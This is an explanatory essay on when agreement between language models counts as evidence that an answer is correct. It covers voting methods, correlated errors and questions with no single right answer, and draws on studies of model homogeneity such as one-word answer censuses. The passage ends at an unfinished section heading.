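# When AI models agree on questions that have no single right answer

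## Why does agreement between models count as evidence of truth?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce answers in ordinary language. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, train such models separately. When people ask several models the same question and get the same answer, they often take the agreement as a sign that the answer is true. This reasoning is old, and it is sound for many questions because they have many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so respondents who agree are probably right.

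Agreement between models is good evidence of the right answer when the question is what the capital of Pennsylvania is. This is much less clear when the question is how many continents there are (schools in different countries teach different counts) or whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, or when the request is "Name a tree". Questions of value, convention, ambiguous wording, unsettled theory and free choice may have no single right answer, or none that anyone could identify from the available evidence, yet models agree on many of them. It is easier to see what that agreement shows after examining why the argument works on other questions.

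### Grading without an answer sheet

People who train or test a model normally compare its answers with an answer key, a list of answers that some group treats as correct. Writing the key gets harder as models improve, and in the extreme case people are marking work they could not have done themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) say that overseers turn to other models for help because human annotation is slow and expensive, and because people find it harder to spot a model's mistakes as it becomes more capable.

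This is why researchers are interested in label-free supervision, which means training or grading a model without correct answers from people. Agreement is about the easiest signal of this kind to collect, because the overseer only has to ask a question more than once and count how many answers match.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used agreement among a single model's answers as evidence that an answer was correct. A model picks its words partly at random, so posing the same problem forty times yields forty somewhat different chains of reasoning. Their method, self-consistency, discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no further training or human labels. Their explanation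 was that a hard problem usually allows several routes to its one correct answer, while faulty chains are less likely to reach the same wrong one. They also noted that the method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set of answers.

A model that misunderstands a problem will tend to repeat the mistake if it is asked forty times, so the natural next step is to take a vote across different models, which is called cross-model consensus. Both methods rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority more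 than 99.999% of the time. Their model assumes that each question has two possible verdicts, one of them correct, so the result applies to questions with a ground truth, meaning an answer that is correct whatever the respondents say and that someone could use to score them.

### The premises and the formula

Inferring truth from agreement assumes that one answer is right regardless of who is answering, that wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, and that errors are independent, so one model's mistake does not make another model more likely to make the same mistake.

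With these in hand the arithmetic is short. Take a question with K possible answers and two models that are each right with probability p. Both are right with probability p². Each is wrong with probability 1 − p, and if errors fall evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers, any particular wrong answer has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). The chance that both models pick that particular one is the square of this, and there are K − 1 wrong answers on which they could meet, so the chance of agreeing on something false comes to (1 − p)²/(K − 1). Adding the two ways of agreeing gives the total chance of agreement, which is also what Goel and colleagues use as their baseline for two unrelated models of equal accuracy. The probability that two agreeing models are right is the true part of that total:

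P(right, given agreement) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1))

Suppose each model is right 60% of the time, so p = 0.6. With eleven possible answers, the formula gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.016), or about 0.96, so two mediocre models are quite reliable when they agree. With only two possible answers, it gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The result is lower because two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question must agree, while with eleven options they can give different wrong answers.

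Agreement between models that are usually wrong can still be evidence of truth if a question has enough possible answers. When p = 0.3 and there are eleven possible answers, agreement raises the probability of being right from 0.30 to about 0.65, but with only two possible answers it lowers it to about 0.16. Agreement counts in favour of an answer exactly when p is greater than 1/K, the chance of picking the right answer by guessing blindly among K options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes the same point about voting, which can still pick the right answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its mistakes are diverse.

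Agreement is also stronger evidence when more models agree. For yes/no questions, Sasahara and colleagues give the probability that a unanimous panel of n independent advisers is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ), where p is each adviser's probability of being right. At p = 0.6, this is the 0.69 above for two advisers, 0.88 for five and 0.98 for ten.

### A case where it works

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, looks like the best recent demonstration on reasoning problems. The panel had four models from four developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every problem once without seeing the others' work. The problems came from seven public benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, all with answer keys.

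In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. On the thirty problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, self-consistency chose a right answer 36.7% of the time and the panel 56.7%. The panel's score was the highest possible, because all twelve candidates were wrong on the remaining problems. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel scored 72.6% and self-consistency 65.4%. The olympiad result probably deserves more weight than the larger gain on AIME, because thirty problems is a very small sample and the 95% interval for the panel's score there runs from 40% to 73%.

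Unanimous cases matter most to an overseer, who would be tempted to accept those answers without checking. In these cases, the panel answered directly.

| Benchmark | Share of problems on which all four models agreed | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 13.1% | 76.9% |
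| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, up to ten options) | 48.0% | 70.2% |

The pattern fits the formula. Answers to competition problems are often numbers or expressions, so there are countless possible wrong answers. MMLU-Pro questions have at most nine wrong options, some more tempting than others, and the panel was unanimous and wrong on about one problem in seven.

Errors were not independent, though. Liu measured how strongly two respondents' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both miss exactly the same problems. Repeated samples of one model averaged 0.68, different models of the Qwen family 0.52, and models from different developers 0.47. Separate development therefore reduces the correlation but leaves much of it. Cross-model consensus still does well on mathematics, seemingly because two models that both get a hard problem wrong tend to give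 different wrong answers.

### Shared mistakes

When models tend to make the same mistakes, they can agree strongly on a wrong answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put yes/no questions to five open models, drew 25 answers from each, and tried five ways of combining the resulting 125 votes, from plain majority to schemes that weight votes by stated confidence. Across four benchmarks, no scheme consistently beat asking a single model once. On the MATH benchmark, the models converged on the same wrong answer for 53% of the questions that more than one model got wrong. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models grow more alike as the models become more capable.

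These are failures of scatter and independence, and the formula can be adjusted for them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) derive one adjustment in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* They redrew charts in eight styles without changing the data, had image-reading models answer questions about each version, and looked at how each model's answers spread over the eight versions. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than 1/L of all the wrong answers, then the most common answer overall must be right when its share is above 1/L. With errors split evenly over three alternatives, a share above one third is enough. If all the errors are the same, L is 1 and no amount of agreement can prove an answer right. On the charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L for the three models lay between 1.33 and 1.50, so an answer would need a share above roughly 67% to 75%.

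Liu instead models the panel using its average accuracy, the correlation of its errors, and how much its wrong answers concentrate on the same few alternatives. The model predicts how often the panel's most common answer will be right, and its predictions differed from the measured rates by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the seven benchmarks.

L and all three of Liu's inputs are defined in terms of the correct answer, as both papers acknowledge, so someone has to measure them on problems with known answers before applying either adjustment to problems without one. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems from the same field are enough. Collecting those takes modest effort in chemistry, but neither adjustment can be calibrated in a field where nobody can label even one problem correctly.

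### When there is no right answer to miss

Now drop the premise that one answer is right. The quantity p was the probability that a model gives the correct answer. If no answer is correct, p is not small or hard to measure; it has no meaning, and neither does the formula built on it. (Where a right answer exists but no evidence could pick it out, p has a meaning and nobody can estimate it, which leaves an overseer in much the same position.)

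The agreement rate, the probability that two models give the same answer to the same question, survives without trouble. Suppose a share s₁ of models gives one answer, s₂ another, and so on. Two models drawn at random both give the first answer with probability s₁², both give the second with probability s₂², and in total:

Agreement rate = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The agreement rate is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. If models spread evenly over 100 answers, the rate is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. If 95% of them give one answer, the rate is at least 0.95², or about 0.90. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban prove the corresponding result for repeated answers from one model. The share of matching pairs estimates the same sum of squares, and the share of the most common answer settles at a value that does not depend on which answer is right. Agreement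 therefore measures how concentrated the answers are, not whether they are correct, and some questions have no correct answer.

An overseer who applies the formula to a question with no single right answer can reach a false conclusion even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose 95% of models respond to "Name a tree" with "oak", out of a hundred trees they might have named. The overseer observes an agreement rate of 0.90, uses the formula to infer an accuracy of p = 0.95, and then calculates a 99.997% probability that two agreeing models are right. But "elm" would not have been wrong, so "oak" was not right in the sense the formula assumes. The overseer has mistaken the answer's popularity for accuracy. Having many possible answers makes coincidental agreement on a wrong one less likely when a right one exists, but here it only increases the overseer's confidence in the mistaken conclusion.

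This is a different failure from a shared mistake, although the two can look the same to an observer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the example "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80% of respondents say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, so the majority is wrong, and p on this question is 0.2. With that value and K = 2, the formula correctly gives two agreeing respondents only about a 6% chance of being right. The overseer's inference was wrong because it assumed an accuracy typical of other questions. An atlas would expose the error, and so might a better-informed model. For "Name a tree", there is no lower value of p to discover and no reference that could settle the answer. Remedies for shared mistakes, such as using models trained on different data or searching for evidence, might change how many models say "oak", but no resulting share would be closer to correct than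 another.

When two models agree on a factual question, the fact itself can be the common cause. Both answer "Harrisburg" because Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital and the texts they learned from record it. When there is no fact to find, the agreement must have another cause, such as overlapping training text, similar training methods, or a habit of picking whatever stands out. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that some pairs of models agree more than chance would allow even when they have to choose between four letters after a string of random characters. Such agreement is evidence about the models and their origins.

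The good track record of consensus therefore does not automatically carry over to questions with no single right answer. Liu's seven benchmarks all have answer keys, which are needed to compute accuracy. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discussion, observes that current tests of collective reasoning in groups of models also score against checkable solutions, which don't exist for problems on which people reasonably hold different views. The 99.5% success rate of unanimous panels on competition mathematics is perhaps evidence about nearby subjects too, but it cannot be evidence about questions for which nobody could compute a success rate.

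Even in a science benchmark, the two failures can be hard to tell apart. Liu inspected all six GPQA problems on which the four models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. On two of them, the models' answers were right but in an unexpected format, and counting those as correct would raise the unanimous panel's accuracy on GPQA from 20 out of 26 to 22 out of 26. On a third, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation, a measure of the heat involved in forming a compound, as 1900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Liu counts this as a real error and describes the key's figure as the same quantity converted to another unit. The four models made the same mistake if the question asked for a value per gram, but if it left the unit open, they followed a textbook convention and the key used a different one.

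## Which questions have no single right answer?

Two people who give different answers to an ordinary factual question cannot both be right. On other questions, both can be right, or one may be wrong although nobody can show which.

There are at least five kinds of question like this. An open-choice question, such as "Name a tree", has many equally good answers. An ambiguous question has several readings, such as "Who won the championship?" when no sport or year is given. The answer to a conventional question, such as "How many continents are there?", comes from a practice that people follow because others do. An underdetermined question can't be settled by the available evidence. The usual example, though a disputed one, is "Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct?" A normative question is about what is good or right, or what ought to be done. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is an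 example, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a single right answer.

### Open choices and ambiguous wording

"Oak", "elm" and "baobab" are all right answers to "Name a tree", and "granite" is a wrong one. A competent model will name a tree almost every time, and "oak" is not a better answer than the others just because models agree on it. Agreement might be evidence of a good answer if the request were "Name the best tree for a small, dry garden", because some trees suit such a garden better than others and a gardener could score them.

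"Who won the championship?" has one right answer for each championship it could refer to. Two models can name different winners and both be right if one answers about tennis and the other about chess. Philosophers call this kind of dispute merely verbal, and Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, suggest it may not be a disagreement.

When two models name the same winner in response to a question that doesn't specify the contest, they have probably interpreted the question the same way and answered it correctly. The formula for agreement applies within that interpretation, but it cannot show that the asker meant the question that way. For example, both models may correctly name the winner of the last Super Bowl when the person was asking about chess. An overseer can usually clear up the ambiguity by asking what the person meant.

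### Conventions

The number of continents depends on how people divide the Earth's landmasses. Most English-speaking countries recognise seven. People in Latin America and parts of Europe often treat America as a single continent, and some people combine Europe and Asia. Current counts range from four to seven.

The best-known account of how such practices work is in the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations where people want their actions to fit together and could achieve this in more than one way. Drivers, for example, need to keep to the same side of the road, but either side would work. He treats the use of language as another example.

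Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in a group's behaviour that everyone follows, expects everyone else to follow, and prefers everyone to follow if at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative that nobody could follow at the same time, and that everyone would prefer to follow if at least all but one followed it instead. The group's members must know that these conditions hold. Lewis later loosens the definition to allow some exceptions.

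A convention can sustain itself. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains that if each person expects the others to conform, each has a reason to conform, and their doing so confirms the expectation. This can happen even if the convention is no better than the alternative. The survival of a rule like driving on the right shows that people have coordinated, which they could also have done by driving on the left.

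Because a convention must have an alternative, uniform behaviour is not enough to show that one exists. Everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, but these are not conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention points out.

The number of continents fits Lewis's account fairly well. Pupils, textbook publishers and examiners all benefit from using "continent" in the same way, and a different count would have served them just as well. A pupil who answers "seven" is right in an American classroom but may lose a mark in a country that teaches six. "Forty" is wrong in both places, so a conventional question can have wrong answers even though its right answer varies between communities.

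*David Lewis On Convention* (2020) argues that the definition is mistaken, and other critics argue that some conventions create a practice instead of solving a problem that existed before it. The rules of chess, for example, created the game. These disputes are about what all conventions have in common. The continents example only requires that another count would have worked, and several countries use one.

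### Evidence that fits more than one answer

Suppose a shopper spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce the idea that evidence may not be enough to determine what to believe. The shopper did buy a particular combination, but if ten models are given only the prices and the total and all answer "two oranges", their agreement cannot have come from that evidence and does not make two oranges any more likely.

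In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem found a similar difficulty in physics. A prediction depends on the hypothesis being tested and on assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other theories. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these is false, but not which one. Duhem's example was Foucault's experiment on light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, the wave theory implied the reverse, and the result favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that the experiment showed only that at least one of the particle theorists' assumptions was false, and that they could have kept the particles by changing a different assumption. Even if the experiment had refuted the particle theory, it would not have proved the wave theory, because light might be neither particles nor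 waves.

Scientists are sometimes right to save a theory in this way. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit but found no planet, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit instead.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges, and argued that anyone could keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others. A person determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street could dismiss the sight of wooden ones as a hallucination.

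Two theories can both fit the observations while one explains more or has more evidence behind it. Larry Laudan makes this point in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), objecting that Quine has shown only what is logically possible, not what is reasonable. Laudan distinguishes two claims. The first is that every theory is as well supported as all its rivals, which would put a flat Earth level with a round one and mean that evidence could not pick out the answer to any scientific question. The second, weaker claim is that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival. He finds no good argument for the first and leaves the second open.

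The weaker claim would be enough to break the inference from agreement, since the evidence doesn't settle a question if even one rival answer is equally good, but someone has to produce that rival. Laudan's objection is a good reason to keep the class of underdetermined questions small, and not to count a question as underdetermined merely because a determined person could keep resisting the evidence.

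Simplicity might still decide between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Quine thought that people choose among possible changes to their beliefs by looking for simplicity, familiarity, broad scope and fruitfulness, and by changing as little as they can. Following such principles, he wrote, "at bottom, is what evidence is". If he was right, models that agreed on the simplest theory might be agreeing on the best-supported one, but only if people can tell which theory is simplest.

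The interpretation of quantum mechanics is a hard case. The theory predicts measurements extremely well, but physicists disagree about what reality lies behind the mathematics. A survey by the journal *Nature*, reported in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025), drew more than 1,100 responses. Of the respondents, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, on which a particle's properties are unsettled until somebody measures them. Another 17% preferred views on which the theory describes only what people know. Many worlds, where each possible outcome happens in its own branch of reality, got 15%, and Bohmian mechanics, where particles follow definite paths guided by waves, got 7%. Spontaneous collapse, which changes the equations so that a particle's spread-out state sometimes becomes definite on its own, got 4%, as did a relational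 view. The squares of these shares add up to an agreement rate of about 0.19, so two random respondents would prefer the same interpretation about one time in five. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct.

Appeals to simplicity haven't settled which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) collects cases of people using Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than necessary, on opposite sides. Some use it against many worlds because nobody can observe the extra worlds, while a defender of many worlds disputes that the Copenhagen interpretation is simple. *Realistic From Far But Far From Realism* (2022) goes further, concluding that beauty and simplicity are about people, not nature. Models that all preferred many worlds might therefore share a standard of simplicity, and someone would still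 have to show that the standard leads to truth.

The example itself is open to challenge. Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, argues that Bohmian mechanics and collapse theories fail to reproduce most of the evidence. Physicists have worked them out for a simplified version of quantum mechanics, but many results, including the calculation that explains the colour of the sky, need quantum field theory. If Wallace is right, the evidence already rules out the answers chosen by about 11% of the survey's respondents. He sets aside the question of how to interpret a single set of equations, though he thinks many worlds is the only coherent reading of the standard ones.

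Underdetermination may also be temporary. In the survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations. If they are right, a better instrument could settle a question that is underdetermined today. An overseer who calls a question underdetermined is claiming that the evidence available now can't settle it, and for the surviving interpretations that may well be true.

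### Questions of value

People can know the same facts about farming and animal pain and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel asks whether a disagreement can be faultless, meaning that one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Most of his examples are about taste, such as whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, but he includes moral value among the possible subjects.

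A short proof seems to show that when two people disagree, one of them must be mistaken. Suppose Olivia believes that Matisse is better and Felicity believes that he is not. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. It is a mistake to believe something untrue, so one of them has made a mistake. The same proof would work for any subject.

One response is to accept the proof and say that Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel thinks this fails to explain why people assume somebody has made an error when they disagree about how many people are in a room, but not when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Another response is that each woman is describing her own preference, so there is no conflict. Kölbel replies that someone who preferred Matisse on Monday may decide by Wednesday that he is not the better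 artist. She can then say that her Monday belief about Matisse was false, although it remains true that she preferred him on Monday. The belief about Matisse therefore cannot be the same as the belief about her preference.

Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. A person is mistaken when she believes something untrue from her own perspective. The rules for counting chairs require everyone's perspective to give the same result, but the rules for judging chocolate ice cream delicious do not, because that judgment depends on how the particular eater responds to it.

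Andrea Iacona, in *Faultless or Disagreement*, accepts the proof but denies that Kölbel has any cases to explain. He imagines two wine connoisseurs comparing a Barolo with a Barbaresco at €100 a bottle. Each prefers a different wine, and they soon drop the subject. Then a friend tastes the Barolo and says it is no better than his own €0.99 boxed wine. Now the connoisseurs argue, because they think he is wrong. Someone who says "This is better" may be reporting a preference, in which case nobody is at fault and nobody really disagrees, or claiming that the wine is better regardless of the speaker's preference, in which case somebody is wrong. Iacona argues that people mix up these two cases and take them for a single dispute that is both faultless and a disagreement.

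His explanation seems more convincing for disputes about wine than for disputes about eating meat. Two people arguing about whether eating meat is wrong rarely accept "I don't like it" as a fair summary of what they mean. On Iacona's account, their claims cannot both be true, and agreement could in principle be evidence for one side. On Kölbel's account, if moral claims belong with claims of taste, two respondents who both call eating meat wrong have shown only that their perspectives match on this point.

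Under the second possibility, agreement should be as uninformative as disagreement. *disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either party to revise a belief. In probability theory, learning that others agree can raise someone's confidence in a claim only if learning that they disagree would lower it.

*Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, is compatible with faultless disagreement if "faultless" describes how people arrive at their beliefs. Two people could then reason without fault and still disagree, even though one of them is wrong. So it is unsettled whether "Is it wrong to eat meat?" has several right answers, one, or none, and disagreement among careful people cannot settle it.

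### Turning the question into a factual one

An overseer can often get a closely related factual question by adding a community, a date or a standard to the original. This is called relativising the question. The new question has an answer people can look up or measure, though it may not cover everything in the original.

| Question | A factual question close to it | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
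| How many continents are there? | How many continents do schools in Brazil teach? | Whether a different count would be more useful |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | What share of adults in Brazil say that eating meat is wrong? | Whether those adults are right |
| Who won the championship? | Who won the men's football World Cup in 2022? | Nothing, if the asker meant this championship |
| Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct? | Which interpretation was the most popular in *Nature*'s survey? | Whether the most popular interpretation is true |
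| Name a tree. | Which tree do English speakers name most often? | Nothing, but the asker would have accepted any tree |

The formula for agreement applies again once the question is about what schools in Brazil teach. Suppose the possible answers are four, five, six and seven, and each of two models is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and evenly spread across the wrong answers, two models that agree have about an 87% chance of being right. The models might share a mistake, such as giving the count used in English-speaking countries, but a reader could catch it by checking Brazilian textbooks.

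Agreement on the number of continents can be good evidence that a community follows a convention, but it is no evidence that the count is correct, because there is no further fact for the count to match. People in Brazil and Australia could each learn what the other country teaches and have no reason to change their own count.

For questions about meat and quantum mechanics, the relativised question omits much more of what was originally asked. As in Kölbel's case of the changed mind, a woman who decides that she was wrong about eating meat is not correcting a mistake about what Brazilian adults think, or about what she herself used to think. It is useful to know what most people here think, but an overseer who treats that as the answer to the original question has assumed that most people are right.

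### Questions that mix several kinds

Many practical questions have a factual part and a normative part. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers £10 to enter the centre, and somebody asks several models whether the policy is fair. It is a matter of arithmetic that a driver who pays once a week loses 5% of a weekly income of £200, or 1% of an income of £1,000. How many drivers on low incomes would pay and how much cleaner the air would become are also factual questions, though they may be difficult. Agreement between models could be evidence about them.

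"Fair" is also ambiguous. The charge is fair if fairness means that everyone pays the same price for the same journey, but not if it means that everyone gives up the same share of their income. The line between a low income and a middle one is partly a convention, since a government could have drawn it elsewhere and officials mainly need to use the same one. Settling these points still leaves the normative question of whether cleaner air for everyone justifies a heavier burden on poorer drivers.

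If four models all answer "yes, it is fair", the overseer cannot tell which part of the question produced the agreement. The models may have made the same estimate of the charge's effects, read "fair" in the same way, or given the same weight to poorer drivers. Asking about each part separately lets the overseer count agreement on the effects as evidence without treating agreement on the judgement about burdens as equally strong evidence. It also helps when the models disagree, because two models may predict the same effects but give opposite verdicts on the policy.

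The split is never complete, because choosing which effects to ask about involves a judgement about what matters. A person who cares about small businesses will want different figures from one who cares about asthma. Once the overseer has chosen an effect, though, its size doesn't depend on anyone's view of fairness, and the city can check the models' prediction after the charge begins.

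## How much do models agree when any answer would do?

Open-choice questions such as "Name a tree" are the simplest way to measure how much models agree for reasons other than a shared right answer.

### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 requests to 105 language models from more than twenty developers. Ninety-five requests had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", each with a different category, and the last was "Pick a word." Nearly every model answered every request eight times, each in a fresh conversation and with word choice set to be partly random. After merging plurals and spelling variants, Parikh had 78,348 usable answers.

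In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools, "rose" 92% for flowers and "Sahara" 99% for deserts. Models' answers varied more in categories where no member stands out. The most common virtue, "honesty", made up only 23% of answers, and the most common gemstone, "diamond", made up 30%.

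Any English word would answer the prompt "Pick a word", but 372 of the 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common was "apple", with 44. The chance that two randomly drawn answers match, calculated as the sum of squared shares, is a little more than one in five.

Models agree more on some of these requests than on questions that have right answers. Four answers drawn at random from the pool of trees are all "oak" about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The four models on Liu's panel all agreed on 53% of olympiad problems and 13% of graduate-level science questions. An overseer who ranked questions by agreement, expecting the most reliable answers at the top, would put "Name a tree" above the olympiad problems. In a category where the most common answer has the median share of 58%, four random answers all match it about 11% of the time, close to the 13% for graduate-level science.

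The 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the whole group, so weak models do not explain the result. The most common answer had an average share of 64% among those 87, against 56% among the other 18. When Parikh dropped the one-word instruction and took the first answer each reply settled on, "oak" still led with 95% and "rose" with 85%, so the instruction doesn't explain the result either. It does affect answers that are people's names. Models asked for a painter in one word said "Picasso" 59% of the time, but without the limit their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

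To compare individual models, Parikh scores each one by its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected its answers are given what all the other models said. If the other models gave N answers to a request, c of them were the answer in question, and V different answers occurred in all (including those of the model being scored), then:

Surprisal = −log₂((c + 1)/(N + V))

Suppose the other models gave 124 answers to "Name a cheese": 63 cheddar, 31 gouda and 30 brie. The model being scored answered cheddar six times, gouda once and feta once, so V is 4 and the denominator is 128. Cheddar scores −log₂(64/128), or 1 bit. Gouda scores −log₂(32/128), or 2 bits. No other model answered feta, so it scores −log₂(1/128), or 7 bits. Without the added 1, its score would be infinite. The model's average for cheese is (6 × 1 + 2 + 7)/8, or about 1.9 bits. Its overall score is the average over all its answers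 in all categories, and each extra bit means its answers are typically half as likely to come from the other models.

Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. The next highest score was 3.68. Mainstream assistants from the major developers had the lowest scores, while most of the highest came from models with light post-training or training to play a persona. A high score doesn't indicate quality. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were given by no other model, but some were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

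Models that don't give the most common answer still tend to agree with each other. Of the condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the inventor answers other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. When Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", they named twelve different fruits, three times as many as for the ordinary request. Even so, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

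### How much do people agree?

People also think of some trees before others, so models may have learned part of this agreement from human habit. Parikh compared the models with norms published in 2004, for which American undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. Counting only the first item on each student's list gives one answer per person. Twenty categories matched the census.

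Models' answers were more concentrated than students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of students'. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Models also rarely gave some of the answers that were second most common among students. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The clear exception to models' greater concentration was countries, where two thirds of the students named their own, the United States. Models named it twice in 820 answers.

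Part of the gap could come from counting eight answers per model and one per person, since a model that repeats itself raises the measured agreement. Parikh therefore counted only each model's most frequent answer in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The leading answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'. The most common answer was the same for models and students in only five of the 14 categories, so the models' agreement is not just a stronger version of the students' preference. Still, 92% of the models' answers matched one that at least one student had given.

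The comparison is limited because listing many trees is a different task from naming one, and because students at American universities around 2004 are a narrow group. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

### Longer answers

Checking whether two one-word answers match is easy, but judging whether two slogans or stories are the same is harder, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

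The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from every model. It reports 25 models in detail. To compare responses, it used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The study then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts.

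For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's own responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without knowing how high two really different answers to the same request would score. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of responses to different requests, which score around 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that because they share a subject. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the comparison as a guide to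 the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of the original responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on whether a clustering program or a language model had sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original experiment, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

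That 61% describes pairs of responses by the same model. The evidence about different models is weaker, because their average similarity ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what responses with different ideas score anyway. Embedding similarity is also an imperfect measure of similarity in meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, while a method that matched the responses sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61. The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models from five families fell by 10% when measured by embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching.

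Exact matching avoids this objection because it needs no threshold. "Oak" and "elm" count as different however close their embeddings are. Schaeffer and colleagues took a similar approach to longer answers by having a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of metaphors, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the labelled responses from 43 of the original models, a river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%, and there were many other rare comparisons. The description of two groups was wrong, but the responses were as concentrated on one idea as the answers about trees in the census. Time was an unusually favourable example for finding agreement, though, because its metaphors were among the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

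A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models might only be answering as people would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of their submissions came from language models. The norms in the census don't have this problem, because people wrote them long before chatbots existed, but they cover only single words. Nobody has yet produced a trustworthy human baseline for the longer requests.

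### Picking, matching and differing

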